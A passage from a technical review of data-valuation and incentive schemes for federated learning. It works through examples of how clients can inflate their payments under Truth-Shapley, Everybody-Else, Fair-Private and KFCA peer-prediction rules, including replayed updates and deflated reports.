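This brings back the shell company attack, in which X gains by splitting its records between two accounts. Lee and colleagues propose payment by the record as a remedy, but the overvaluation attack exploits that form of payment. X can also combine the two attacks. Once it has two accounts, the clients in the first step are x1, x2 and y, so the weights are again those in the first table and X can reach 0.75 by lying. Truth-Shapley therefore needs a server that knows who owns each account.

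When nobody cheated, Truth-Shapley guided data selection about as well as the ordinary Shapley value. Averaged over all tasks, the next model scored 63.8 with Truth-Shapley and 63.7 with Shapley when the server kept a fixed number of top blocks, and 67.2 with either method when it kept the blocks above the median. When the server kept blocks with above-average scores, the next model scored 66.1 with Truth-Shapley and 67.5 with Shapley. Most of that gap comes from handwritten digits, where federated averaging reached 67.7 per cent accuracy with Truth-Shapley and 77.9 per cent with Shapley.

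The zeros for Truth-Shapley under attack are weaker evidence than they seem. The attacker can inflate a run only by using all of its own data, and Truth-Shapley computes client totals only from runs in which the attacker is already supposed to use all of it. An attacker following the sign rule therefore never lies. None of the experiments give the attacker data from elsewhere.

The guarantee also doesn't cover how a client's total is split between its own blocks, which still depends on runs with partial data. Suppose one of X's blocks is good and the other is useless. If X trains on both whenever the server asks it to train on either one, the two blocks look equally valuable. X's total stays the same, but the useless block might now pass the selection threshold for the next model.

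### A client with worthless data

Truth-Shapley's guarantee depends on the assumption that, in any run where a client is supposed to use its complete dataset, the client believes no other data it could use would produce a better model. Zheng and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a rational client who knew of better data would have used it to train the joint model and earned more.

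Client i from the first example, whose data is worthless, breaks the assumption if it can find a decent dataset. Each client in that example has a single block, so Truth-Shapley equals the Shapley value, and the false solo run gives i the same 0.4 under both.

The defence of the assumption is weak here too. If i had used the borrowed data honestly from the start, the worths would have been v(i) = 0.8 and v(ij) = v(j) = 1, and i would have received 0.4, the same as it gets by lying. Any extra drawback to putting the data into the joint model, such as a licence that allows tests but forbids commercial use, therefore gives i a reason to lie. The finished joint model is the easiest thing to borrow, but it doesn't exist until the main training is over, so the argument that i would have used it earlier can't apply.

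A competitor may also prefer to withhold useful data. Suppose a model trained on i's records alone is worth 0.8, one trained on j's alone is worth 1.0, and one trained on both is worth 1.2. If i contributes its records throughout, it gets ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5. If it uses them only in its solo run, it still gets 0.4, and j never receives a model trained on them. A bank might accept the loss of 0.1 to avoid helping a rival.

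Truth-Shapley stops an owner of good data from profiting by its own partial runs, which is a real improvement when clients hold several blocks. It does much less about free-riders. Almost any public dataset on the subject is better than a free-rider's worthless data, so the assumption is least plausible for the client that should receive zero under the null player axiom.

### Avoiding the extra runs

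The per-round game has no extra runs for clients to falsify. Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa (2022), in *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, prefer it partly because releasing the extra models may leak more about the clients' data. However, the per-round game is vulnerable to replayed and predicted updates. Each client in their system also contributes part of the test data, so a client can manipulate the evaluation by supplying test cases that resemble its own training records.

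*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* describes a different attack on ordinary distributed training. One participant adds small batches of synthetic data, tuned to the labels other participants lack and to the evaluator's quirks. This substantially raises the participant's measured contribution without reducing the model's overall quality.

Pooling the data with a trusted party, which addresses replays, also rules out false runs, provided that each owner hands over its dataset once, before training. In *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026) study when owners will submit honest data in the first place. They define a coalition's worth as the log probability that its model assigns to a hidden validation set, minus the log probability assigned by a model with no data. Payments are semivalues of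 this game, so a null player still gets nothing.

The logarithm in v deters false reports. Suppose a client with no data cannot tell whether a patient in the validation set is ill or healthy. If it submits nothing, the prediction stays at 50 per cent and the client earns 0. If it invents records that push the prediction to 90 per cent, it gains ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 when the prediction is right and loses 1.61 when it is wrong, an average loss of 0.51. If v were accuracy, the client would lose nothing on average by inventing records, because the model would be right half the time either way.

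Sim and colleagues prove that a data owner maximises its expected payment by submitting everything it truly knows, if the others are also honest. This is close to what Truth-Shapley has to assume. In experiments with three data owners, one owner tried withholding half its data, adding noise to its labels or features, submitting its data three times, and injecting mislabelled synthetic records. Honesty earned the highest payment on every dataset. With enough noise in the validation labels, however, honesty sometimes stopped being the best choice, because a noisy or smaller dataset made the model less confident and the logarithmic score penalised it less.

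They also tried replacing the validation set with a portion of each owner's data, which was used to score everyone. This worked only if each owner's reward left out the score on its own portion. Otherwise, an owner could raise its payment by submitting training data that predicted that portion well.

The proof covers Bayesian models. All the owners must accept the model's starting assumptions, and each can submit only one dataset. Sim and colleagues leave federated learning to future work. Hospitals that can't pool their scans would need another way to commit to their data before the joint model exists.

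Owners can also lie about what the data cost them. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* considers a market in which only the owner knows this cost, and shows that neither leave-one-out nor Data Shapley payments lead owners to report it honestly. It instead uses a Myerson payment from auction theory, which pays each chosen seller the highest cost they could have reported and still been chosen. Sellers who exaggerate their cost therefore can't raise their payment, and may lose the sale.

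## Scores set by the other participants

When a consortium uses secure aggregation, the server never receives a readable update from any one client, so clients calculate their own scores. Falsifying a score is easier than falsifying a training run, because the client only has to send a different number and doesn't have to train anything. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues propose that clients score each other instead, and they give up the null player property to make this work.

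### How secure aggregation hides an update

An update can reveal private data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a phone keyboard whose model has a parameter for each word. That parameter changes only if the user typed the word, so anyone who reads the update can list the user's recent words. The server doesn't need to read individual updates, because averaging requires only their sum.

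In their protocol, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. In the toy round with three clients, the updates weighted by record count were +0.025, −0.005 and +0.02. Suppose the first and second clients agree on 7, the first and third on 3, and the second and third on 5. They send 10.025, −2.005 and −7.98. The server can learn nothing useful from any one of these figures, but they add up to 0.04, the change it needs. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so a masked value is equally likely to be any number in the range.

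If a client drops out halfway, its random masks stay in the sum. Clients therefore split their secrets into pieces and hand them to one another, so that a large enough group can rebuild a missing client's masks. A dishonest server could unmask a client's data by pretending that the client had dropped out. To prevent this, each client adds a second mask, and the others release the pieces of one mask or the other, never both. With 1,024 clients and about a million parameters, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection.

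The original protocol becomes slow in very large groups because every client exchanges keys with every other. *DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) has a small committee of clients do the adding, which is 4.6 times as fast as the previous best method for 100,000 clients. This speedup matters little for a consortium of ten hospitals.

### Four kinds of coalition

The server can test the starting model, which is the coalition of nobody, and the joint model, which is the coalition of everybody. Each client can build two more coalitions that only it can see. It adds its own update to the starting model to get the coalition of itself alone, and subtracts its update from the joint model to get the coalition of everybody else. Ten clients can therefore test 22 of their 1,024 coalitions between them. With three clients, this method covers all eight coalitions.

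A has to calculate its own leave-one-out score. Some older schemes also relied on clients' own statements, such as how much data they held, and Xu and colleagues note that this leaves these schemes vulnerable to clients who lie.

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues define two scores that use only the four visible kinds. Both apply to a single training round. The server adds updates with fixed weights, so a client that sends zeros is a true null player, and every client has the same test data. The first score, Fair-Private, averages what client i adds to everybody else and what it adds to nobody:

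α(i) = ½ × [v(all) − v(all but i)] + ½ × [v(i) − v(nobody)]

The server then pays each client in proportion to its α, so that the payments add up to v(all). Fair-Private satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom, but not additivity, because of the rescaling. In the original game it pays A, B and C 0, 1 and 2, the same as the Shapley value. It also improves on leave-one-out when data overlap. The ten hospitals with identical records get nothing under leave-one-out, but here each has an α of ½ and receives a tenth of the income.

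Fair-Private fails when clients add value only to coalitions of intermediate size. Suppose a model works once any three of ten clients have joined. No client adds value alone, and removing any one client from the full group loses nothing, so every α is 0 and the formula divides by zero. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues consider this case very unlikely. But if measurement noise gives one free-rider an α of 0.001 in such a game and leaves the rest at 0, that free-rider receives the entire income.

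### The Everybody-Else score

Under Fair-Private, A still supplies the numbers that determine its own α. The second score, Everybody-Else, uses the same measurements but leaves each client's numbers out of its own score. Client j compares the joint model with its own solo model, and the model without j with the starting model:

r(j) = [v(all) − v(j)] + [v(all but j) − v(nobody)]

Both differences measure what the other clients contribute as a block. Client i's score is the sum of r(j) over all clients except i, divided by 2(N − 1)². One factor of N − 1 averages over the reporting clients, and the other splits each block's value equally among its N − 1 members. The server again rescales the scores to add up to v(all).

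In the original game, the honest reports are 6 from A, 4 from B and 2 from C. A's score is (4 + 2) ÷ 8 = 0.75, B's is (6 + 2) ÷ 8 = 1, and C's is (6 + 4) ÷ 8 = 1.25. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues use this example to show that a null player receives a positive score. They argue that the sum mostly reflects client i's contribution because i is the only client present in every block that counts towards its score.

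Pejó and Jaramillo Velez published an earlier version of the score in a short article in *ERCIM News*. It used only the first difference and let each hospital test on its own patients, since a model that suits one hospital may not suit another. This version gives A, B and C scores of 3, 4 and 5, in the same proportions as 0.75, 1 and 1.25.

### How close the score is to equal division

The claim that the sum mostly reflects i's contribution is incorrect. The calculations below apply the printed definition and do not come from the paper.

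Take an additive game, in which each client adds a fixed amount w(i) to any coalition. The Shapley value pays w(i). Everybody-Else pays

w(i) ÷ (N − 1)² + [1 − 1 ÷ (N − 1)²] × v(all) ÷ N

This is an egalitarian Shapley value with a weight of 1/(N − 1)² on the Shapley value and the rest on equal division. The weight on the Shapley value is 1/4 with three clients and 1/64 with nine, so with nine clients a null player receives about 98 per cent of an equal share.

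Suppose nine clients together earn 9 million, eight of them contribute equally and the ninth sends zeros. Each of the eight receives about 1,002,000 and the free-rider receives about 984,000. If the free-rider started to train and raised the income by 1 million, it would keep an eighth of the increase, compared with all of it under the Shapley value.

Overlapping data don't change the picture much. If the eight useful clients hold interchangeable records, so that any one of them could have produced the full model, the free-rider still gets 90 per cent of an equal share. In any game, client i's fraction of the income is

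[1 − r(i) ÷ R] ÷ (N − 1)

where R is the sum of all the reports. As long as no report is negative, nobody can receive more than 1/(N − 1) of the income. A client that produced the entire value of a nine-member project would get an eighth of it.

This happens because secure aggregation lets each client value the other members only as a block, so its two numbers don't distinguish the best member from the worst. Clients' scores can therefore differ only because each score leaves out a different report.

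### The experiments

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues split each of four image datasets unevenly among nine clients and calculated the scores in the tenth round of training. They compared the resulting rankings with those from per-round Shapley values, using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Dataset | Leave-one-out | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else | Cosine similarity |
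|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Tissue samples | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Brain scans | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The two new scores reached between 0.83 and 0.98 when compared with Shapley values from the retraining game, while leave-one-out reached between 0.48 and 0.75. With 15 clients, the new scores stayed above 0.84, although they used only 32 of more than 32,000 coalitions. These are good results for ranking clients that report honestly.

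They are much less informative about payment. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues recognise that amounts matter, and point out that shares of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97 produce the same ranking as shares of 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35 but divide $10,000 very differently. To compare amounts, they measure the distance between two sets of scores after subtracting the lowest score in each set and dividing by the mean.

That step removes what a free-rider gains. In the original game, Everybody-Else scores of 0.75, 1 and 1.25 become 0, 0.25 and 0.5 after the subtraction, and 0, 1 and 2 after the division. The Shapley values also become 0, 1 and 2, so the measured distance is zero, although Everybody-Else pays A 750,000 and the Shapley value pays A nothing. The same happens in every additive game. If the true contributions were 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97, the Shapley value would divide the $10,000 into $100, $200 and $9,700,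 and Everybody-Else would divide it into $2,525, $2,550 and $4,925, but the distance would again be zero.

The paper uses the scores for two other tasks. In the first, nine clients had between none and all of their labels randomised, and the server weighted their updates by their normalised scores, which trained a better model than plain averaging. In the second, one client deliberately shifted its labels, and both new scores usually ranked it last, almost as reliably as per-round Shapley values did. Neither task depends on the size of the payments, and none of the experiments includes a client that sends zeros, noise or a replay.

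### A false report still pays

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues call a score manipulation-resistant if "no client can directly manipulate their own score". In their proof for Everybody-Else, they check that A's two numbers don't appear in the sum for A, but the numbers do appear in the total used for rescaling.

Suppose A claims that its solo model is worth 3 and that B and C would have achieved 0 without it. A's report falls from 6 to 0. Before rescaling, A's score is still 0.75, while B's drops to 0.25 and C's to 0.5. These add up to 1.5, so the server doubles them to distribute the full value of 3. These figures also follow from the definition and are not in the paper.

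| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-Private, honest reports | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Everybody-Else, honest reports | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Fair-Private, A lies | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Everybody-Else, A lies | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

With three clients, the lie leads to the same division of income under both scores. In larger groups, the lie does less harm under Everybody-Else. Among nine clients in an additive game, a null player that makes the equivalent claim takes half of the income under Fair-Private, but its share under Everybody-Else rises only from 10.9 to 12.5 per cent.

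The others have the same reason to lie. If A and B both report 0, they get 1.5 each, and C, which contributed two thirds of the value, gets nothing. If everyone lowers their report to the same small figure, they split the income equally. A client could also claim that its solo model beats the joint model, which does happen in real training. If A's report were −3, A would receive the entire income, and the server would have to charge B half a million to pay C half a million. The server would at least need to refuse negative reports.

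Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a client could deflate its report to reduce the scores of others, but they don't mention that the client would gain by doing so. They suggest looking for anomalous reports or replacing the sum with a median. Anomaly detection would have trouble because an honest report from a strong client is also low. If A copied C's honest figure of 2, its report would not look anomalous, and A's payment would rise from 0.75 to 1.125.

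A median has a worse drawback, because it can give the free-rider a full share. In the nine-client example, the free-rider's honest report is 2 × v(all) and each of the others reports 1.75 × v(all). The median of any eight of these reports is 1.75 × v(all), so every client gets the same payment, although a lone liar can no longer change anything. With three clients, a median changes nothing, because the median of two reports is their average.

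The threat model assumes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but would read private information if it could. Clients train honestly, then try to maximise their own scores or reduce those of others. The model excludes collusion and clients with multiple identities. The second exclusion matters a great deal because the scores are so close to equal division. If the free-rider in the nine-client example opens a second account that also sends zeros, its combined share rises from 10.9 to 19.8 per cent. Under the Shapley value, both accounts would earn zero.

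### Sharing out the total without the leak

Leaving out the rescaling would stop A from gaining by lying. In the example, A would receive 0.75 whatever it reported, but if it lied, half of the income would not be paid out.

In *Impartial division of a dollar*, de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008) study this problem for partners who must divide a profit by judging each other. They look for rules that follow the reports whenever these all agree, and under which no one's report affects their own share. For three people, only one rule qualifies, and it pays out less than the full dollar whenever the reports conflict. For four or more, many qualifying rules always pay out the full dollar.

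These rules split the dollar into as many equal parts as there are people. For each part, one person steps aside, and the rule divides the part among the others without using that person's opinion. The method may not pay out the whole part, and the person who stepped aside gets the remainder. Nobody can change their own share, because they have no say over the remainder either.

A consortium could borrow the idea of stepping aside if it had a version of Everybody-Else that never overpaid, but it could not use the rules as they stand. The rules require each person to say how much one colleague deserves compared with another, which a client can't tell under secure aggregation. A bank could also still lie about the block to harm a competitor, without losing anything itself.

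### The case for giving up the null player property

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues describe the loss of the property as "a small trade-off" because free-riders can send noise or random weights instead of detectable zeros. An axiom about players who contribute exactly nothing would therefore catch few of them.

This is a fair description of the axiom's limits, but it doesn't justify the payment. As shown earlier, a client that sends random noise also earns little on average under plain Shapley payment with fixed weights, but it earns nearly a full share under Everybody-Else. The argument also fits badly with the rest of the paper. Secure aggregation hides a zero update like any other, so the server couldn't detect it, and the threat model assumes that every client trains honestly, which excludes these free-riders.

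A better argument, which the paper doesn't make, is that scores can't satisfy the null player property when there are four or more clients, a client's own report must not affect its score, and only the four kinds of coalition are visible.

To see why, take any reports from the clients other than A. For A to be a null player, A must be worth 0 alone, and the other clients together must be worth v(all). Only A reports on those two coalitions, and the rule ignores A's reports when it scores A. A must also add nothing to any other coalition. In particular, for any other client B, A and B together must be worth the same as B alone, and everyone except A and B must be worth the same as everyone except B. With four or more clients, nobody reports on the pair or on the coalition that lacks both, so their worths can be whatever makes A null.

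So whatever the other participants report, their reports are consistent with some game in which A is a null player. A rule that satisfies the null player axiom must therefore always pay A nothing. The same argument applies to every other participant, so the rule never pays anyone. This holds even if the consortium considers only games in which adding a client never makes the model worse.

With three clients the argument fails, because the group without A and B is simply C, and C does report on its solo model. The following score keeps the null player property and uses only the reports of B and C:

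½ × [v(A, B) − v(B)] + ½ × [v(A, C) − v(C)]

This rule is a semivalue, and in the original game it pays 0, 1 and 2 million. But its payments don't always add up to the income, and no rule of this kind can guarantee that they will. Suppose any one or two clients are worth 1 million and all three are worth 3 million. B and C would make the same reports in a game where A was null and B and C together were worth 3 million. A's payment depends only on those reports, and a null client gets 0, so A must get 0 in both games. By the same reasoning B and C must also get 0, so none of the 3 million is paid out.

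The paper makes the related claim that no score can be linear, efficient and compatible with secure aggregation. This is too strong, because equal division is all three. The claim does hold for four or more clients if the score must also satisfy symmetry and the null player axiom. The Shapley value is the only linear, efficient score that satisfies both, and computing it requires coalitions that nobody can test under secure aggregation.

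To restore the property, a consortium therefore has to make more coalitions visible or check what clients report about themselves.

### Scoring clients by groups

The server can learn something about individual clients without any reports if different groups take part in different rounds. *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Pejó, Tótth and Biczók, 2020) uses the fact that many systems select a random subset of clients each round. If a round improves the model more than the previous round did, everyone in the later round gets +1 and everyone in the earlier one gets −1. If a round makes the model worse, everyone in it gets −1. Over 100 rounds, the scores of good clients gradually separate from those of bad ones.

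In tests with 5, 25 and 100 clients, the method ranked clients by label quality much better than chance, though less accurately in larger groups. No client can lie, because the server does all the measuring. The scores are not payments, however. Even the best client's score tended to fall over time, and the score of a client that sends zeros depends on the clients it takes part with. The paper describes the whole effect as a privacy leak, "a bug, rather than a feature", and suggests having every client take part in every round to stop it. Companies in a consortium usually do this.

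FedGT, a method by Xhemrishi and others, assigns clients to overlapping groups, each of which runs its own secure aggregation, and the server infers from the group results who is harming the model. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) combines these groups with the plus and minus points of Quality Inference and repeats the test every round. The experiments used 15 clients, up to seven of whom shifted their labels. On unevenly split CIFAR-10 photos, the combination detected attackers with F1 scores between 0.72 and 0.88, compared with 0.38 to 0.74 for a cosine method that needs individual updates.

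The combination ranked data quality better than leave-one-out on uneven data, with correlations of 0.79 against 0.61 on the photos and 0.68 against 0.58 on skin lesions. Leave-one-out did better on evenly split photos, with a correlation of nearly 1.00 against 0.94.

Smaller groups hide each member less well, so Jaramillo Velez and colleagues reject this approach for strict privacy. Xhemrishi and colleagues choose groups so that the server can't isolate one client's model within a round. They warn that this protection may weaken late in training, when a client's models barely change between rounds and the server can combine groups from several rounds.

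### Making every coalition visible

Exact marginal contributions seem incompatible with secrecy. To measure what A adds to B and C, the server needs the models of B and C with and without A, and subtracting one from the other yields A's update. Alipour and Amiri (2026), in *Efficient Decentralized Multi-task Dataset Valuation via Model Merging*, work around this problem for a data market. Each seller trains a shared starting model on its own data. The sellers then run a secure aggregation for every coalition of at least two sellers, and the buyer tests the merged model.

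Before sending anything, the members of a coalition secretly agree to shuffle the model's internal units in the same way. The shuffled model gives the same predictions, but subtracting it from another coalition's model produces nonsense. The buyer can then calculate all of the Shapley formula except contributions to the smallest coalitions, because the buyer may never see an individual seller's model. If the merging uses fixed weights, everyone in an additive game with nine sellers gets seven ninths of their Shapley value, and a null player still gets zero. With nine sellers, the rankings correlated with those from full retraining at 0.89 on image tasks and 0.86 on language tasks.

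Nine sellers need 502 separate aggregations. The masks are also weaker than those of Bonawitz and colleagues, because each seller shares its mask with the whole coalition, so one seller who colludes with the buyer can expose everyone else's model. The buyer can check that the masks are consistent, but this doesn't show whether a seller sent the same model to every coalition, so the kind of false partial runs described earlier are still possible.

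*PrivaDE* (2025) lists a protocol that calculates each round's Shapley values on encrypted updates, with the help of two central servers. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues object to the heavy computation this requires.

*BlockFLow* (Mugunthan, Rahman and Kagal, 2020) drops secure aggregation. Clients add noise to their models to protect their data, then share the models, and each client tests every other client's model on its own records. A client's model score is the median of the results for its model. Its final score is the lower of its model score and a second score for how closely its evaluations matched the medians, so a client that reports results far from the medians loses money. In tests with 50 clients, colluding groups of fewer than half the clients raised one another's model scores but ended up with lower final scores than the honest clients.

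BlockFLow handles false reports better than Everybody-Else does, but it requires verified identities and an honest majority. It doesn't keep the null player property either, because it measures accuracy from zero. If the best model is right 90 per cent of the time and an untrained one 50 per cent, the untrained one gets a model score of 0.56 and the best gets 1.

### Checking a client's own report

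If the server could verify what A says about itself, it could use Fair-Private without giving up the axiom. Cryptographers can already do something similar with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. *ZK-Value* (2026) applies them to Shapley values for nearest-neighbour classifiers, where the calculation only involves ranking training records by their distance from each test case.

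A client in a consortium would have to prove that its two test results came from the same update that it masked and sent to the server. For a neural network and a full test set, the proof would probably be much larger. A client that sent a zero update would again be paid zero, but the proof would not show how a client got its update. A free-rider that replayed the group's last step could therefore prove its score as easily as an honest client.

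## Paying for honest effort instead of measured contribution

Payment by a verified score can still reward a replay. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, starts from the behaviour a group wants and looks for payments that make it each member's best choice. Truth-Shapley did this for one kind of false report while keeping most of the Shapley axioms. Peer prediction, an older family of mechanisms, also does without the value function v. It pays people according to how their reports compare with other people's on the same questions, even when nobody can check the reports directly.

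A payment rule also has to meet a different test, because training costs a client money and the value function v leaves out that cost. The rule must pay a client at least that much more for honest work than for doing nothing.

### Bonus and penalty questions

Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, apply peer prediction to joint training with a rule they call KFCA. In one version, the server reduces each client's update to a list of signs, plus if the client raised a parameter and minus if it lowered it, so each parameter becomes a question with two possible answers. In the other version, each client reports the labels its trained model gives to the same public examples.

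To pay a client, the server pairs it with a random peer and draws some bonus questions. The client earns 1 for each bonus question on which their answers match. For each bonus question, the server also draws two other questions and deducts 1 if the client's answer to one matches the peer's answer to the other. Answers to different questions match only by chance, so the deduction removes the agreement that the pair would have reached by luck. Two clients that always answer "plus" earn nothing overall, because they match on every bonus question and lose the same amount in deductions.

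The expected payment therefore depends on how much more often two clients agree than chance predicts. If a is the sign that the client found in training and b is the sign that its peer found, the excess is

Δ(a, b) = P(a and b together) − P(a) × P(b)

Suppose that every parameter has a correct sign, that plus and minus are equally likely, and that honest clients each get a tenth of the signs wrong, independently of one another. Both find plus with probability ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.41, against 0.25 by chance, so the excess is 0.16. The full matrix is:

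| | Peer finds plus | Peer finds minus |
|---|---|---|
| Client finds plus | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| Client finds minus | −0.16 | +0.16 |

The expected payment per bonus question is the sum of the entries where the two reports match. Honest clients report what they found, so each earns 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. A client that trains and then reverses every sign gets the other two entries, which sum to −0.32.

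### A report unrelated to the truth earns zero

If a client sends zeros, a constant or random signs instead of training, its answers match the peer's equally often on the same question and on different questions, so the bonuses and deductions cancel out on average.

This is a strategic counterpart of the null player axiom, and it is stronger in one respect. KFCA pays nothing for an update of all zeros, even when the server averages updates and the sender may therefore not be a null player. Witt and colleagues also calculate that a client that trains only half the time earns half as much, as does an honest client whose peers train only half the time.

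KFCA simplifies Correlated Agreement, a rule from *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) that *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) had already used to pay clients. Correlated Agreement pays for any combination of reports that occurs more often than chance, so the server must first estimate the whole matrix of correlations from everyone's reports. A client that reverses all its signs keeps its full payment, because plus and minus now occur together more often than chance. When Witt and colleagues tried this with one malicious client, the global model got worse while the client's reward stayed high. KFCA pays only for identical reports, which makes the reversal unprofitable.

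### What KFCA assumes

The categorical-world condition requires identical reports to occur more often than chance would predict, and different ones less often. With two possible answers, it requires only that each client be right more than half the time. Witt and colleagues, who named the condition, tested it by dividing handwritten digits among five clients with five degrees of unevenness. It held for all ten pairs of clients under every split, but under the most uneven one, an honest client's expected payment was only 0.039.

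The payment falls to zero if two clients have no knowledge in common, for instance if each has seen a single, different class. Witt and colleagues consider this correct, since such clients can't validate each other. But a hospital with rare cases may earn very little, because no other client has the same information.

The other assumption is that most clients are honest. If a fraction λ of a client's peers reverse their signs, an honest client in the example earns 0.32 × (1 − 2λ). That is 0.128 when three peers in ten reverse their signs, and zero when half do. If every client did so, the reports would agree as well as before, so the server could not detect the reversal.

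The server must also keep reports secret until all of them are in, because a client that copied a peer's signs would match that peer perfectly. In Witt and colleagues' blockchain version, each client first publishes a cryptographic hash of its report and reveals the report only after a random draw has picked the pairs. To deter clients from using false names, they suggest requiring a deposit or restricting membership. Without such a check, an owner could train once, submit the result from two accounts and collect two full payments.

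### Shapley values, cost and language models

Witt and colleagues compared KFCA with exact Shapley values for ten clients training a small digit classifier. Depending on the test, the clients held similar data, different mixes of digits, different amounts of data, wrong labels or noisy images. When the rewards were rescaled to add up to 1, those from KFCA were closer to the Shapley values on average than those from Correlated Agreement.

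The method also needed far less computation than methods that estimate Shapley values. Its computation grows with the number of clients, the number of peers each one is compared with, and the length of the reports. With ten clients, three peers each and the classifier's 21,840 parameters, the server makes about 655,000 sign comparisons. An exact per-round Shapley calculation would test 1,024 models on the whole validation set.

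KFCA's closeness to Shapley values is weaker evidence than its savings, because no client in these runs was idle, and in some of the five settings the clients were so similar that equal shares would probably also have been close to Shapley values. In general, KFCA payments need not match Shapley values. Ten hospitals with identical records would each earn a full payment for training, even though any one of them could have produced the model.

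In a second set of experiments, some clients cheated. Clients adapted language models for general use, finance, medicine and programming, training only small add-on modules. An honest client earned between 0.21 and 0.45. If plus and minus were about equally common, two honest clients therefore agreed on roughly 71 to 95 per cent of the signs. Clients that sent zeros or random noise earned nothing, and those that reversed their signs earned about −0.4. A client that sent honest signs for three quarters of the parameters and random ones for the rest earned about half of what an honest client did, less than the three quarters that the formula implies.

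### A replay is an informative report

The model behind KFCA assumes that a client either trains or sends something unrelated to the truth. A client that replays the group's last change does neither, because replaying takes almost no work and many of the signs it sends are right.

Suppose that a fifth of the replay's signs and a tenth of an honest client's are wrong, and that the errors are independent. The replay matches an honest peer with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The payment subtracts the 0.5 expected by chance, so the replayer earns 0.24, three quarters of the honest client's 0.32.

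An honest client still earns more than a free-rider, but the gap has to cover the cost of training. The gap is 0.32 against a client that sends noise but only 0.08 against a replayer, so the consortium must pay four times as much per point to deter the replayer. Each honest client then receives at least four times what its training cost. The consortium could recover the excess with an entry fee of three times the training cost. The replayer would then break even, but a client that sent zeros would owe the whole fee.

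These figures may favor the honest client. A replay averages many clients' work, which removes much of their individual noise, so most of its errors come from parameters whose correct direction has changed since the last round. If only a twentieth of its signs were wrong, the replay would earn 0.36, more than the client that trained. The errors may also not be independent, because a replay includes the peer's own previous update, and a peer that repeats its mistakes will agree with the replay on those too.

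The closest test by Witt and colleagues used a client's own old updates. Updates from two to five rounds earlier earned less the older they were, and one from the first round earned the least, but all earned something. Witt and colleagues did not test the group's most recent change, which is fresher and draws on everyone's data.

### How far successive updates agree

Researchers have measured how predictable updates are in federated learning, because predictable updates take less data to send. The results vary with the model. *Exploiting Correlations in Federated Learning* (Edin, Kieffer and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions of one client's updates over time. For a simple linear model, the updates stayed closely aligned whether the client took one training step per round or 32. For a small image network, they aligned strongly in two phases of training. For ResNet18, a network with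 11 million parameters, the alignment weakened as the client took more steps between rounds.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Federated Learning by Exploiting Spatio-Temporal Correlations of Gradients*, also used ResNet18 and found that gradients were highly similar between adjacent rounds, especially in a few layers that hold about three quarters of the parameters. Those layers would largely determine a replayer's payment, since KFCA's sign version draws its questions from the parameters. The two studies' results may differ because of their training settings, which suggests that a consortium should measure the similarity in its own runs.

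Both studies measured cosine similarity, while KFCA counts signs. As a rough conversion, if the values in two updates follow a bell curve, a cosine similarity of 0.8 means that about a fifth of the signs differ. *An Efficient Gradient-Aware Error-Bounded Lossy Compressor for Federated Learning* (2025) finds that the signs in one round often predict those in the next, sometimes after reversing all of them. A free-rider who simply replays the previous signs would lose money in a round with such a reversal, but they see the same sequence of global models and could learn to reverse their signs too.

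The global updates that a replayer copies can be steadier still. *Federated Learning in Mobile Edge Networks* (2019), a survey, describes experiments behind CMFL, a traffic-saving method, with a digit classifier and a model that predicts the next word. More than 99 per cent of the normalised differences between successive global updates were below 0.05. CMFL therefore uses the last global update as an estimate of the next one and scores a client's update by the share of its signs that agree with that estimate, so a replayed update would get a perfect score.

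### When the free-riders agree with one another

Two replayers send the same signs, or nearly the same if they add a little noise. In the example, two replayers match on every bonus question and on half of the penalty questions, so each earns 0.50. The formula gives these payments per bonus question:

| | Peer trains | Peer replays |
|---|---|---|
| Client trains | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Client replays | 0.24 | 0.50 |
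| Client sends random signs | 0 | 0 |

A client's best response is to do what its peer does, whether that is training or replaying. Both clients are paid more when they replay, and replaying costs almost nothing. Once about 24 per cent of a client's peers replay, replaying earns more than training even before subtracting the cost of training. In a consortium of ten, three replaying clients are therefore enough to make replaying more profitable for a fourth, although most members are still honest. The guarantee for an honest majority does not cover this case, because it concerns clients that reverse their signs.

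The version with public examples has a similar weakness. Every client receives the global model, so an idle client can use it to label the examples. If several idle clients do this, their labels agree completely.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that the problem is general. Its example is students who grade one another's essays. Reading an essay takes effort, but anyone can see its length at a glance. If everyone grades by length, the grades agree and the students collect their rewards. For any rule that relies only on participants' reports and is designed without knowing how honest reports are distributed, there are situations in which everyone does better by reporting a signal that takes no effort to observe. Such a signal can have the same pattern of agreement as one that takes effort, and it then earns the same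 payment.

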